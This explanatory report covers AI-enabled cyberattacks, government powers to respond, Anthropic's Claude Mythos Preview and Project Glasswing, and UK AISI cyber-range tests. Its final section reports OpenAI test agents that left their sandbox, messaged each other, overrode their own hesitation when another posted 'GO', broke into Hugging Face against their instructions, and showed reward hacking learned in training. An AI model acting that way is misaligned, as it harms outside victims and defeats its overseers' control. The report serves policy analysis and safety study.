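# AI-enabled cyberattacks and government authority to respond to national and global cyber emergencies

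## How cyberattacks work and who is responsible for stopping them

A cyberattack is an attempt to spy on, disrupt or damage computers or the things they control, usually over a network. Criminals attack mostly for money. They steal data, or they lock it up and demand a ransom. Governments attack to spy, to prepare for war and sometimes to do harm. Both now use artificial intelligence, which can do a growing share of the work. An attack that moves faster than the computers' owners can respond raises the question of what a government may do in their place.

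Responsibility is more complicated in federal systems, so this report uses "state" only for a member of a federation, such as Nevada, and "country" for a nation, such as Costa Rica.

### Flaws, fixes and AI models

Almost every large program contains mistakes. A mistake that lets someone do something the system's owner did not intend is called a vulnerability, and hardware can have vulnerabilities too. An exploit is the procedure, or in computing more often the piece of code, that turns a vulnerability into access or damage. Suppose a company sells a million door locks that open for anybody who lifts the handle while pushing. The defect in the lock is the vulnerability, and lifting while pushing is the exploit. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the maker does not know about, so even an owner who has done everything right is exposed to it.

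Once the maker learns of the defect, it can send out a patch, a software update that removes the vulnerability. A patch protects only those who install it, and some owners have good reasons to be slow. A hospital has to check that the update does not break a scanner, and a power plant may have to shut equipment down to apply it. Publishing a patch can also help attackers find the vulnerability, since anyone can compare the old version with the new one and see what changed.

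An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human input. For example, a chatbot can describe the trains to Leeds, while an agent can look up the timetable, buy the ticket and try again if the payment fails.

An open-weight model is an AI model whose files anyone can download and run. A company that offers its model only through its own service can close an attacker's account, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot shut off a copy on the attacker's own machine. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, notes that attackers with a capable open-weight model can work offline, beyond anyone's oversight.

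### An ordinary intrusion, stage by stage

Security specialists commonly describe intrusions using ATT&CK, a catalogue from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. It lists fourteen kinds of activity, from reconnaissance to "impact", which *What Is MITRE ATT&CK®?*, an explainer from the network security company F5, defines as damaging or destroying systems or data, or otherwise making them unavailable. Five stages are enough to follow an invented but ordinary case, in which a criminal group tries to extort money from a regional hospital.

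The group looks for a target by scanning the internet for organisations that run a certain remote-login product, because the group has an exploit for an old version. The hospital runs this product and has not installed the patch. Scanning took little human effort even before AI, since simple programs can check very large numbers of addresses. People then had to judge which of the thousands of organisations found could pay and which had weak defences.

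Getting in is easy here because the exploit already exists. If the hospital had kept its software up to date, the group would have needed a stolen password, an employee it could trick, or a zero-day. For a long time, only a few specialists could find a zero-day and write a reliable exploit for it, and the work could take them months. Most criminals lacked that skill, so they depended on known vulnerabilities.

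The first account the group controls belongs to a booking clerk and can do very little, so the attackers look for a way to gain administrator privileges, which would let them change settings and read everything. They search for carelessly stored passwords or another vulnerability inside the network. They also work out which machines hold the patient records and backups, and move from one machine to the next while trying not to set off alarms. Every network is different, so a fixed script could not do all this. A person had to look at each result and decide what to try next, often for days, so the number of victims a group could handle at once was limited by its operators' time at least as much as by their skill.

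The last stage is theft or destruction. The group copies the records, deletes the backups, encrypts what is left and sends a ransom demand. Running the destructive program takes little expertise, while the hospital has the harder job of rebuilding its systems as it treats patients.

AI affects each of these stages. A February 2026 review by Bengio and colleagues found that it had mainly made existing attack methods faster or larger in scale and had created few new ones. In a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one AI system working alone found 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in real software. An AI developer reported in November 2025 that attackers had automated 80 to 90% of the effort of an intrusion and relied on people only for critical decisions. Bengio and colleagues still judged that AI systems could not reliably complete a long attack,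 because the systems lost track of what they had done or could not recover from simple errors. The reviewers knew of no real attack that AI had carried out from start to finish. Their review came before July 2026, when OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Defenders can use the same AI abilities as attackers to find vulnerabilities first and patch them. But a hospital or grid operator needs assurance that an AI tool will not break anything, and there is no standard way to provide it. Attackers do not need that assurance, because if a tool fails on one victim, they can move on to the next.

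### Who defends what in the United States

The owner of a computer system is the first party responsible for stopping attacks on it. A law that Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 defines critical infrastructure as systems so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy or public health and safety. Private companies own much of this infrastructure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. Federal programmes to protect it therefore often depend on those companies being willing to take part, spend money and disclose break-ins.

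The federal government has also had trouble deciding what counts as critical infrastructure. According to the same briefing, an early national database had grown to 77,069 entries by 2006, including petting zoos and water parks. A later priority list had 1,404 entries in 2021, and the agencies and companies meant to use it told congressional auditors that it was not very useful.

The *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024), a draft that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released for public comment, gives the clearest account of who does what in response to a serious incident. A private victim leads and pays for its own response. CISA, the civilian agency that coordinates cyber defence, leads federal help in protecting and restoring systems, and gives that help outside the federal government on request. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) leads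 the pursuit of the attacker, warns victims who may not know they have been attacked, and tries to freeze or recover stolen money. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates what the intelligence agencies know and tries to get it declassified enough for others to use. These roles do not depend on the draft being adopted, because the published 2016 plan, as described in a CISA question-and-answer sheet (2023), divides the work in the same way, with CISA's parent, the Department of Homeland Security, in charge of protecting systems.

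The military has a limited role. US Cyber Command, which conducts its operations in computer networks, defends the military's own systems and may help against foreign threats in circumstances specified by law. In a civilian emergency, the Department of Defense normally waits for a request from one of the lead agencies or an order from the president.

State and local governments defend against cyberattacks and are also victims of them. They run their own systems, their police investigate computer crimes under state law, and a governor can send in the National Guard, the part-time military force that each state maintains. The Congressional Research Service reports that in March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security directed that most functions for managing risk to critical infrastructure move to the states. The department also ended the legal arrangements that had let companies and officials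 discuss these risks in confidence since 2006.

CISA shrank at the same time. By early 2026 it had lost about a third of its staff, and two centres that shared threat information with state and local governments had lost funding, according to CyberScoop's *Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same*. The government has since partly changed direction. A strategy published in October 2026 promises to remove attackers from critical infrastructure and equip advisers in ten regional offices, according to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out plan to push cyber adversaries out of US critical* (2026). The White House announced in November that CISA had added more than 200 people and expected to hire over 400 more. Even all of those hires would not make up for the net loss of nearly 1,000 jobs since January 2025, a figure that MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization,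 CISA Hiring Push* (2026) takes from a congressional hearing.

### Five kinds of government power

Being responsible for an incident is different from having the power to act on it. The mildest power is to inform and advise, which CISA does when it publishes a warning or sends experts to an organisation that has asked for them. This requires no coercion and few people object to it, but the owner of a system can ignore the advice.

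A government can also order an organisation to act. CISA can issue emergency directives to federal civilian agencies, but not to companies in general. The Secretary of Energy can order electricity grid operators to take emergency measures once the government has declared a grid security emergency, which it can do for reasons that include a cyber intrusion. The organisation must still do the work itself, and an order does not give it more technicians if its own are overwhelmed.

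Governments can also act directly on a private organisation's systems. Since 2021, the FBI has removed attackers' software from privately owned computers under court warrants. Australia has gone further with a legal "step-in power" that lets government staff work on a private organisation's systems when the owner cannot or will not. The objection is practical as much as legal, since people who do not know a control system can break it.

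Disrupting an attacker means seizing servers, freezing accounts, or breaking into the machines that run the attack. Mondaq's *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy* (2026) reports that the administration's March 2026 strategy promised to use the government's full range of offensive operations. Companies generally cannot legally break into an attacker's machines, because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids unauthorised access to a computer and makes no general exception for one that belongs to an attacker. Governments also struggle when the attacker is in a country that will not cooperate or works through the hijacked machines of innocent people.

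The newest power is to restrict the AI model an attacker uses by having its maker withdraw it, delay it or limit who has access to it. The US government did this in 2026. Unlike the other powers, such a restriction can simultaneously affect every attacker who depends on the model. It also affects defenders who use the model to find and patch vulnerabilities, and it does not affect open-weight copies that people have already downloaded.

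### What makes an incident national or global

Most intrusions hurt one organisation and the people who rely on it. Federal policy calls an incident significant when it is likely to do demonstrable harm to interests such as national security, the economy or public health, and officials use a severity scale to judge this. An attack usually spreads from one victim to a whole country through something the victims share.

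One attack can affect many organisations, often through software they share. When thousands of organisations run the same program, a single exploit can work against all of them. An attack on a supplier can also spread harm to the people who rely on its products. In March 2026 a hacking group linked to Iran's intelligence ministry attacked Stryker, an American maker of medical devices. The attack wiped 200,000 devices and delayed surgeries, according to Semafor's *Hackers hit Patel email while cyber defenses weakened by shutdown*. Most of the patients affected had never dealt with Stryker directly. Failures spread more slowly through chains of dependence. Hospitals need electricity and water, water pumps need electricity, and the crews who repair the grid need telephones. For this reason CISA has drawn up a list of 55 national functions, such as supplying power or water, and uses it to trace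 how a failure in one would affect the others. An organisation can be a weak link in such a chain without meeting the legal definition of critical infrastructure.

The WannaCry attack of May 2017 shows how far an attack can spread through shared software alone. WannaCry was a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer without anyone's help. It encrypted the files on each computer and demanded payment in bitcoin. It spread through a vulnerability in Microsoft Windows, using an exploit that had leaked from the US National Security Agency. Microsoft had published a patch two months earlier. Within days the worm had reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted around a third of the trusts that run the public hospitals, and they cancelled thousands of appointments. It stopped spreading largely because Marcus Hutchins, a British security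 researcher, registered a web address that he had noticed the worm checked for before it ran. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

WannaCry spread without a human operator nine years before the incidents of 2026, but it relied on a single exploit. That exploit failed on patched computers, and WannaCry could not generate a new one.

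## Claude Mythos Preview and the race to patch, 2026

On 7 April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model. Unlike WannaCry, it could find new vulnerabilities and write exploits for them, mostly without human help. Anthropic attributes this ability to the model's skill at writing and reasoning about code. In its announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company wrote that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Over a few weeks, its staff had used the model to find thousands of zero-days in widely used software, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

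Some of these vulnerabilities were old. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, would have let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video program that many other programs rely on, was in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem. Both flaws had been patched by the time Anthropic described them.

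Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It said in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model. Instead, it gave access to organisations that maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Eleven joined at launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 others also received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. The programme later added about 150 organisations in over 15 countries, in sectors including power, water and health care, according to Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, a summary of an Anthropic post.

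### What the model found

Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing: An initial update* that by 22 May it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Anthropic also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects itself. The model reported 23,019 vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Specialists, nearly all from six outside security firms, checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed that 90.6% were real vulnerabilities, but only 62.4% were high or critical.

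In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the well-known security writer Bruce Schneier denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and complained that Anthropic was withholding the details that would let anyone check. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold them, since publishing an unpatched vulnerability helps attackers, but this meant that outsiders could not verify the largest numbers.

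In September, after Anthropic updated its public ledger of findings, Patrick Garrity (2026) compared the ledger with the company's claims in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data. Anthropic's total had reached 26,153 findings, about a tenth of which had reached the software's maintainers. The ledger listed 202 as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 421. Among findings that both the model and the maintainers had rated for severity, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

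Garrity also doubts the claimed accuracy, because the ledger contained more withdrawn or duplicate findings (247) than fixed ones. That comparison is probably too harsh, because a maintainer can dismiss a bad report in an afternoon but may take months to patch a good one. Bad reports will therefore dominate the early results, though the shortage of fixes is harder to excuse.

### How the UK government tested it

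The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described its own experiments on Mythos Preview in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In one set, a model has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The hardest of these tasks are meant for people with at least ten years' experience, and no model could complete any of them before April 2025. Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon scored slightly higher on AISI's expert tasks, with 71.4% to Mythos Preview's 68.6%.

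A real intrusion takes many such steps in a row, so AISI also builds simulated company networks, or cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers and takes 32 steps, from looking around the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. The model starts with access to the network, and the designers deliberately left vulnerabilities for it to find. Another range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on industrial equipment. In December AISI added results from a much harder range, Zero Energy.

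| Model | Test reported | Simulated network | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | Zero Energy | none |
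| GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

AISI has also tried to measure how quickly models are getting better at hacking. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each task in a set of narrow hacking tasks, then works out the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier and smaller model, that length was 16 minutes. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated that this length doubles every 4.7 months, down from the eight months AISI had estimated in November 2025. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat both trends. Mythos Preview completed all six of the tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt, so the test could not measure its limit. The exact rate of progress is uncertain because there are only six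 such tasks and few timed human attempts at them, but models are clearly improving.

Zero Energy was meant to be a test that models would not solve so quickly. It simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with strong security settings and no planted way in. The models' one goal was to take administrative control of the research systems, and they had no login details. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded every time, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. That summer, GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved the best result on The Last Ones, ahead of a later Anthropic model, as The Decoder reported. The typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), while GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. AISI had spent five months building the test,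 according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*, and the Astra models solved it the first time the institute used it.

The result has large qualifications. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. One important Windows protection was also off, because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest patches. Mathur explained in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup mistake let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. The network had automatic protection, but no staff who might notice unusual activity and disconnect a machine.

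That last omission matters most when applying the result to a real organisation. The security company Irregular found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model succeeded in all of the company's network attack simulations but in only 52% of its tests of evading detection, almost the same rate as GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had no success against fully hardened targets. A bank with a security team working day and night is therefore harder to attack than these tests suggest, while a school district with nobody on duty at night is closer to the test conditions.

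Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, took a similar view. Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. The simulated network may have been more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

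### The race, step by step

Fixing a vulnerability in a widely used program takes several steps. Somebody finds it, checks that it is real and reports it to the program's maintainers, who write and publish a patch. Every organisation that uses the program then has to install the patch. A skilled attacker may find the vulnerability independently and use it before a patch exists. A less skilled one can wait for the patch, study it to learn what was wrong, and attack organisations that have not yet installed it.

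AI helps both attackers and defenders find vulnerabilities faster. Garrity counted 18 vulnerabilities that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, a sign that different searchers are already finding the same ones. An attacker with a similar model could find a vulnerability before defenders do. In May 2026 Google reported a zero-day exploit that criminals had developed with AI. One case is little basis for estimating how often this happens, but it shows that criminals are using AI to develop exploits before a patch exists, when prompt patching is no defence.

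Checking and reporting vulnerabilities falls almost entirely on defenders, because an attacker can skip nearly all of this work. Anthropic normally has someone reproduce the problem, reassess its severity, look for an existing fix and write to the maintainers. When maintainers ask for findings without these checks, the company sometimes sends them directly, as it had with 1,129 by late May. By then it had reported 530 serious vulnerabilities in open-source software and had confirmed another 827 but not yet reported them. Some maintainers, already dealing with large numbers of poor AI-written bug reports, asked Anthropic to slow down.

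Maintainers took two weeks on average to write a patch for a serious vulnerability that Mythos Preview had found. By late May they had patched 75 of the 530, though for most of these vulnerabilities the industry's customary 90 days had not yet passed. Companies fixing their own code moved faster. Customers using Claude Security, an Anthropic tool built on a publicly available model, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. So AI can speed up patching too, at least when the person who finds the problem also has the authority to change the code.

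Once a patch is public, attackers studying it race against owners installing it. The industry usually waits about 45 days after a patch before publishing the vulnerability's details, so that users have time to update, but attackers no longer wait for those details. Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, calculated that the average time from a patch to the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. AI did not cause that drop, which came before models could write serious exploits. AI is now putting pressure on an interval that was already very short, and the NCSC advises organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours.

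### Why installing a patch takes so long

Few hospitals or water companies can install a security update within hours. A bad update can also cause the kind of outage it was meant to prevent. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world, with no attacker involved. Administrators therefore have good reason to test an update before installing it on an intensive care ward's computers.

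Hospitals also do not fully control their own equipment. The software in a scanner or an infusion pump belongs to the manufacturer, and a hospital that changes it without the manufacturer's approval may lose support or make the device unsafe. Any update has to wait until no patient needs the device.

Some equipment at power and water companies predates the cyber threats it now faces. Energy companies still run systems that were not designed to connect to the internet, according to *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, an ITPro article about the NCSC's annual report. Sam Thornton, chief operating officer of the security company Bridewell, told ITPro that older operational systems may be difficult to patch or unable to support modern security controls. Faster patching does not help such systems. The NCSC advises taking them off the internet, which a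 utility can do only if its staff have another way to reach remote sites such as pumping stations.

Local governments have fewer technicians and a more unusual mix of systems. The same few people may maintain the computer systems for a county's tax records, jail, emergency call centre and library. Counties in the United States have also lost some federal support.

Patching also solves only part of the problem, because a fully patched hospital can still lose its records to someone with a stolen password. The NCSC found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways, two of which were phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into helping, and the misuse of valid accounts.

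### Giving defenders the model first

Project Glasswing is an example of differential access, in which a developer gives its most capable model to defenders before others can use it. OpenAI similarly offered a version of GPT-5.5 only to security professionals, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. In October Anthropic opened a wider scheme in which qualifying security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access.

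The case for this depends on how organisations share software. When Microsoft fixes a vulnerability in Windows, the fix reaches every customer who installs the update, so a few dozen well-chosen organisations can protect a great many others. The alternative is to rely on the model to refuse harmful requests, and refusals are imperfect. In OpenAI's own jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still let through about one in twelve. OpenAI had also said before the release that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "Critical" level, at which a model can, for example, develop working zero-day exploits for many well-defended critical systems without human intervention.

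Defenders benefit from a head start only if they fix vulnerabilities before open-weight models catch up. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI estimated in July that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, compared with six to ten months a year earlier. If that gap held for Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have been due between August and November 2026, although AISI warned that its estimate might not hold after such a large jump. In September Anthropic's ledger still showed only 202 fixes. The open-weight models were also cheaper. A full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far. Haigh expects open models to match GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities during 2027.

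The main objection is that this arrangement leaves out small operators. A company chose the first partners, which were some of the world's largest technology companies and a very large bank. Supporters can answer that a small town is protected indirectly, through Windows and the other software it uses, and that the later expansion included water and power organisations.

That answer works for software that updates itself. It is much weaker for other software, where the programme may even do some harm in the short term. Attackers can use each published patch to find the flaw it fixes, and there are now many more patches. One release from Palo Alto Networks, a Glasswing partner that makes network security products, contained over five times the usual number. Organisations that install patches every week benefit, but one that installs them twice a year now has a longer list of publicly known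 holes. The objection is sound, but giving the same model to a water utility with two technicians would not help much, because they would have more problems to fix and no more time to fix them. They need people to install the patches, or equipment that somebody else keeps up to date.

Another weakness is that defenders come to depend on access that others control. In June 2026, a US government order suspended Anthropic's later models, and such an order takes the tool away from defenders too.

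### Whether attack or defence gains more

The simplest argument that AI favours attackers is that they need only one way in, while a defender has to close them all. Drew Breunig made an economic version of this argument, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) shared in April. AISI had found that Mythos Preview got further the more its testers spent on computing. Breunig reasoned that if this continues, a defender has to spend more on finding exploits than attackers will spend on using them, so security depends on who has more money.

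AISI's result does not quite support this. Its testers measured how far a model got through networks deliberately built with vulnerabilities, where a model with a larger budget will find more of them. The result does not show whether an ordinary program contains an endless supply. A program's maker also has advantages over attackers. It can search the program once, before release, on behalf of all its users, and can usually read the source code, which an attacker often cannot. The maker of a program with a million customers can afford a great deal of searching.

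The argument that AI favours defenders in the long run depends on the supply of vulnerabilities being limited. Anthropic expects developers to catch vulnerabilities before they ship software, so that hacking eventually becomes far less common. If so, each generation of models should at some point find fewer vulnerabilities in a well-maintained program than the one before. In Firefox, however, Mozilla has so far found over ten times as many using Mythos Preview as with its predecessor. Mozilla may be clearing a backlog built up over decades, or each better model may turn up a new layer of vulnerabilities. It is too early to tell, but in the second case an attacker with next year's model will always be able to get into this year's software.

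Even if the optimists are right about Firefox, their argument applies only to software that somebody still maintains. Firefox updates itself on most people's computers within days. A pump controller from the 1990s whose manufacturer has closed will keep its vulnerabilities until someone replaces it, while models that can find them keep getting cheaper.

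## The Hugging Face breach by OpenAI's models, July 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. No person had told them to. In its technical report, OpenAI called the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation.

### What the models did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known vulnerability and must write a working exploit, then prove it works by retrieving a hidden piece of text. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests because it wanted to measure its models' full capabilities. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 95% of the agents that took part in the attack ran on a research model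 that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated with help from Redwood Research, another AI safety group.

The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but they left their test environment. About 1,200 of them found a way to message each other, and roughly 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which they had guessed might hold material about the test.

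The models got in using login details exposed online and zero-days in Hugging Face's systems. They ran commands on dozens of servers and took full control of at least one. They also downloaded four private collections of source code and copied keys to the company's cloud accounts and staff messaging system. Less than 13 hours after first running a command on one server, they had administrator-level access across several groups of servers.

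Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, taken over four and a half days from 9 to 13 July. The agents had opened only five datasets of customer content, all apparently connected with the test. The company found no tampering with the public models it hosts or the software it distributes. It still had to rebuild machines, replace passwords and keys, and bring in outside investigators. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in an update to its first public statement that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services, one of them as a staging post.

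### Who noticed and who stopped it

Hugging Face noticed the attack first, using AI to pick out suspicious signals from its security records. When its staff asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which they ran on their own machines. The company described this in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, when it still did not know who the attacker was.

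The attack was already fading when Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. A large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. METR suspects that some outside process ended their runs but does not know what it was.

OpenAI did not know that its models were involved when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents taking administrator control of a group of research computers in OpenAI's internal systems. Staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alarm. On 20 July they found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files, and the two companies worked out that they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI first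 disclosed at a security conference on 5 August that the agents had coordinated the attack.

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent exchanging messages and cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, an alarm led staff to an ExploitGym run that was scanning the research network, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over an internal system. The responders repaired it and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

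### Whether the models did what they were told

One view is that this was a hacking test that worked too well, and the test conditions clearly explain part of what happened. OpenAI's test pushes models towards advanced attacks along complicated routes, and the models found real vulnerabilities, which OpenAI reported to the software's maker. OpenAI's first statement described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. Some tasks may also have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from that group. When OpenAI later ran the test with ChatGPT's normal instructions and tools, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by as much as a hundredfold.

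There is better evidence that the models pursued a goal their developer had not intended. METR found that the instructions allowed only one specified vulnerability per task and warned agents that they would fail if they used anything else. Breaking into Hugging Face therefore violated rules the agents had been given. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent's reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. That agent paused, then continued when another agent posted "GO". A few agents refused to take part, and one described the attack as "clearly unethical".

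METR found that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the test would be marked, and that they had already worked out how to produce the hidden text. OpenAI and Hugging Face had both first concluded that the agents wanted the test's solutions. The agents believed that a marker would read their work and reject an answer obtained by the wrong method. OpenAI's version of the test had no such marker, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

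Training explains much of this. OpenAI found that the research model had earned rewards by taking shortcuts during training, a behavior researchers call reward hacking. In one exercise, an agent that had to recreate a program without seeing the original broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and scored well. In July the models took the kind of shortcuts that training had rewarded, even though their instructions forbade it.

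METR's investigation had limits. OpenAI set the dates it covered and could remove confidential material. Three investigators had six days on site and over a thousand very long records to review, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading. That model had taken part in the attack, and its summaries may be biased in the agents' favor. The agents' own words are stronger evidence, and OpenAI published similar ones.

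### An attack without an attacker

The difference matters because criminal law usually requires that a person acted intentionally. If OpenAI's staff had aimed the models at Hugging Face, prosecutors could have treated the models as tools and charged the staff under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Bruce Schneier asked why nobody was bringing such charges and compared the breach to the Morris worm. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread across the early internet and disabled thousands of computers. He had not meant to cause the damage, but a jury convicted him.

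The comparison with Morris is weaker than it looks because he deliberately sent his program into other people's computers, while OpenAI was trying, badly, to contain its models. An appeal court held that prosecutors did not have to prove Morris intended the harm. But the main hacking offences in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act require intentionally accessing a computer or knowingly sending a damaging program, and on the published evidence nobody at OpenAI did either.

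People were still responsible for the conditions that made the attack possible. OpenAI's staff switched off the filters, and they restarted the tests two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal system. Civil law deals with carelessness more easily than criminal law, so Hugging Face might have a claim for its losses even if no one committed a crime. The prospect of damages could push developers to contain their models better, but it would not deter an agent in the middle of an attack, because the agent has no money to lose and cannot go to prison.

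Retaliation is even harder. Schneier thought the breach would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. For a week, Hugging Face had evidence of a sophisticated attack but did not know its source. It suspected a jailbroken commercial model or an open-weight one, and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. If the victim had been a power company and the evidence had pointed to a laboratory in Shanghai, officials might have had to decide how to respond before anyone could tell whether it was an accident or an act of war.

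Other developers have had similar incidents, though none publicly reported was on this scale. Meta disclosed in August that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system after a testing company misconfigured its internet access, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news item on Representative Ted Lieu's website. By then, METR had documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, leaving test environments or faking results, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports. That total includes faked results, which are much less serious than a break-in, so it is weak evidence of how often agents attack outsiders.

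### Who could have ordered a halt

Between 11 and 13 July, when the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems, only private companies could stop them. OpenAI could have shut down the models at any time, and needed no legal authority to do so because it owned the computers. Hugging Face could block access to its own systems and ask for help from Modal, a cloud company, because the agents were working from the account of one of Modal's customers. But Hugging Face could not shut down the models themselves, and it did not know whose they were.

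No federal statute plainly allowed an official to order a developer to stop an internal test. CISA's emergency directives do not bind private companies such as OpenAI. The FBI could have asked a judge for a warrant, and Hugging Face could have asked a court to order OpenAI to stop, but both would first have had to learn that OpenAI was involved. The president's broadest emergency powers over commerce require a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad, and this one came from an American company.

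A rule that applied only when a company released a model would not have covered the main model involved in the breach, because OpenAI never planned to release it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, citing the breach.

Even a clear power to halt would have been useless without information. OpenAI had the early warnings, but its security leaders did not understand them. Hugging Face's investigation found the name of an OpenAI server, but the two companies did not make the connection until 20 July, a week after the attack ended. A duty to report the June alarm to an outside body might have helped more, though the staff who handled that alarm did not think it serious enough to stop the run.

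### What OpenAI changed

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused research-cluster work that let frontier models execute code or use tools with internet access. By 25 July it had stopped all use of the research model and locked away the model's files. In August it paused part of the training of models intended for release, and on 26 August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

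OpenAI also began using automated monitors to read the models' written reasoning during tests and alert staff at any hour. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that these monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI made it after spending weeks studying this behaviour.

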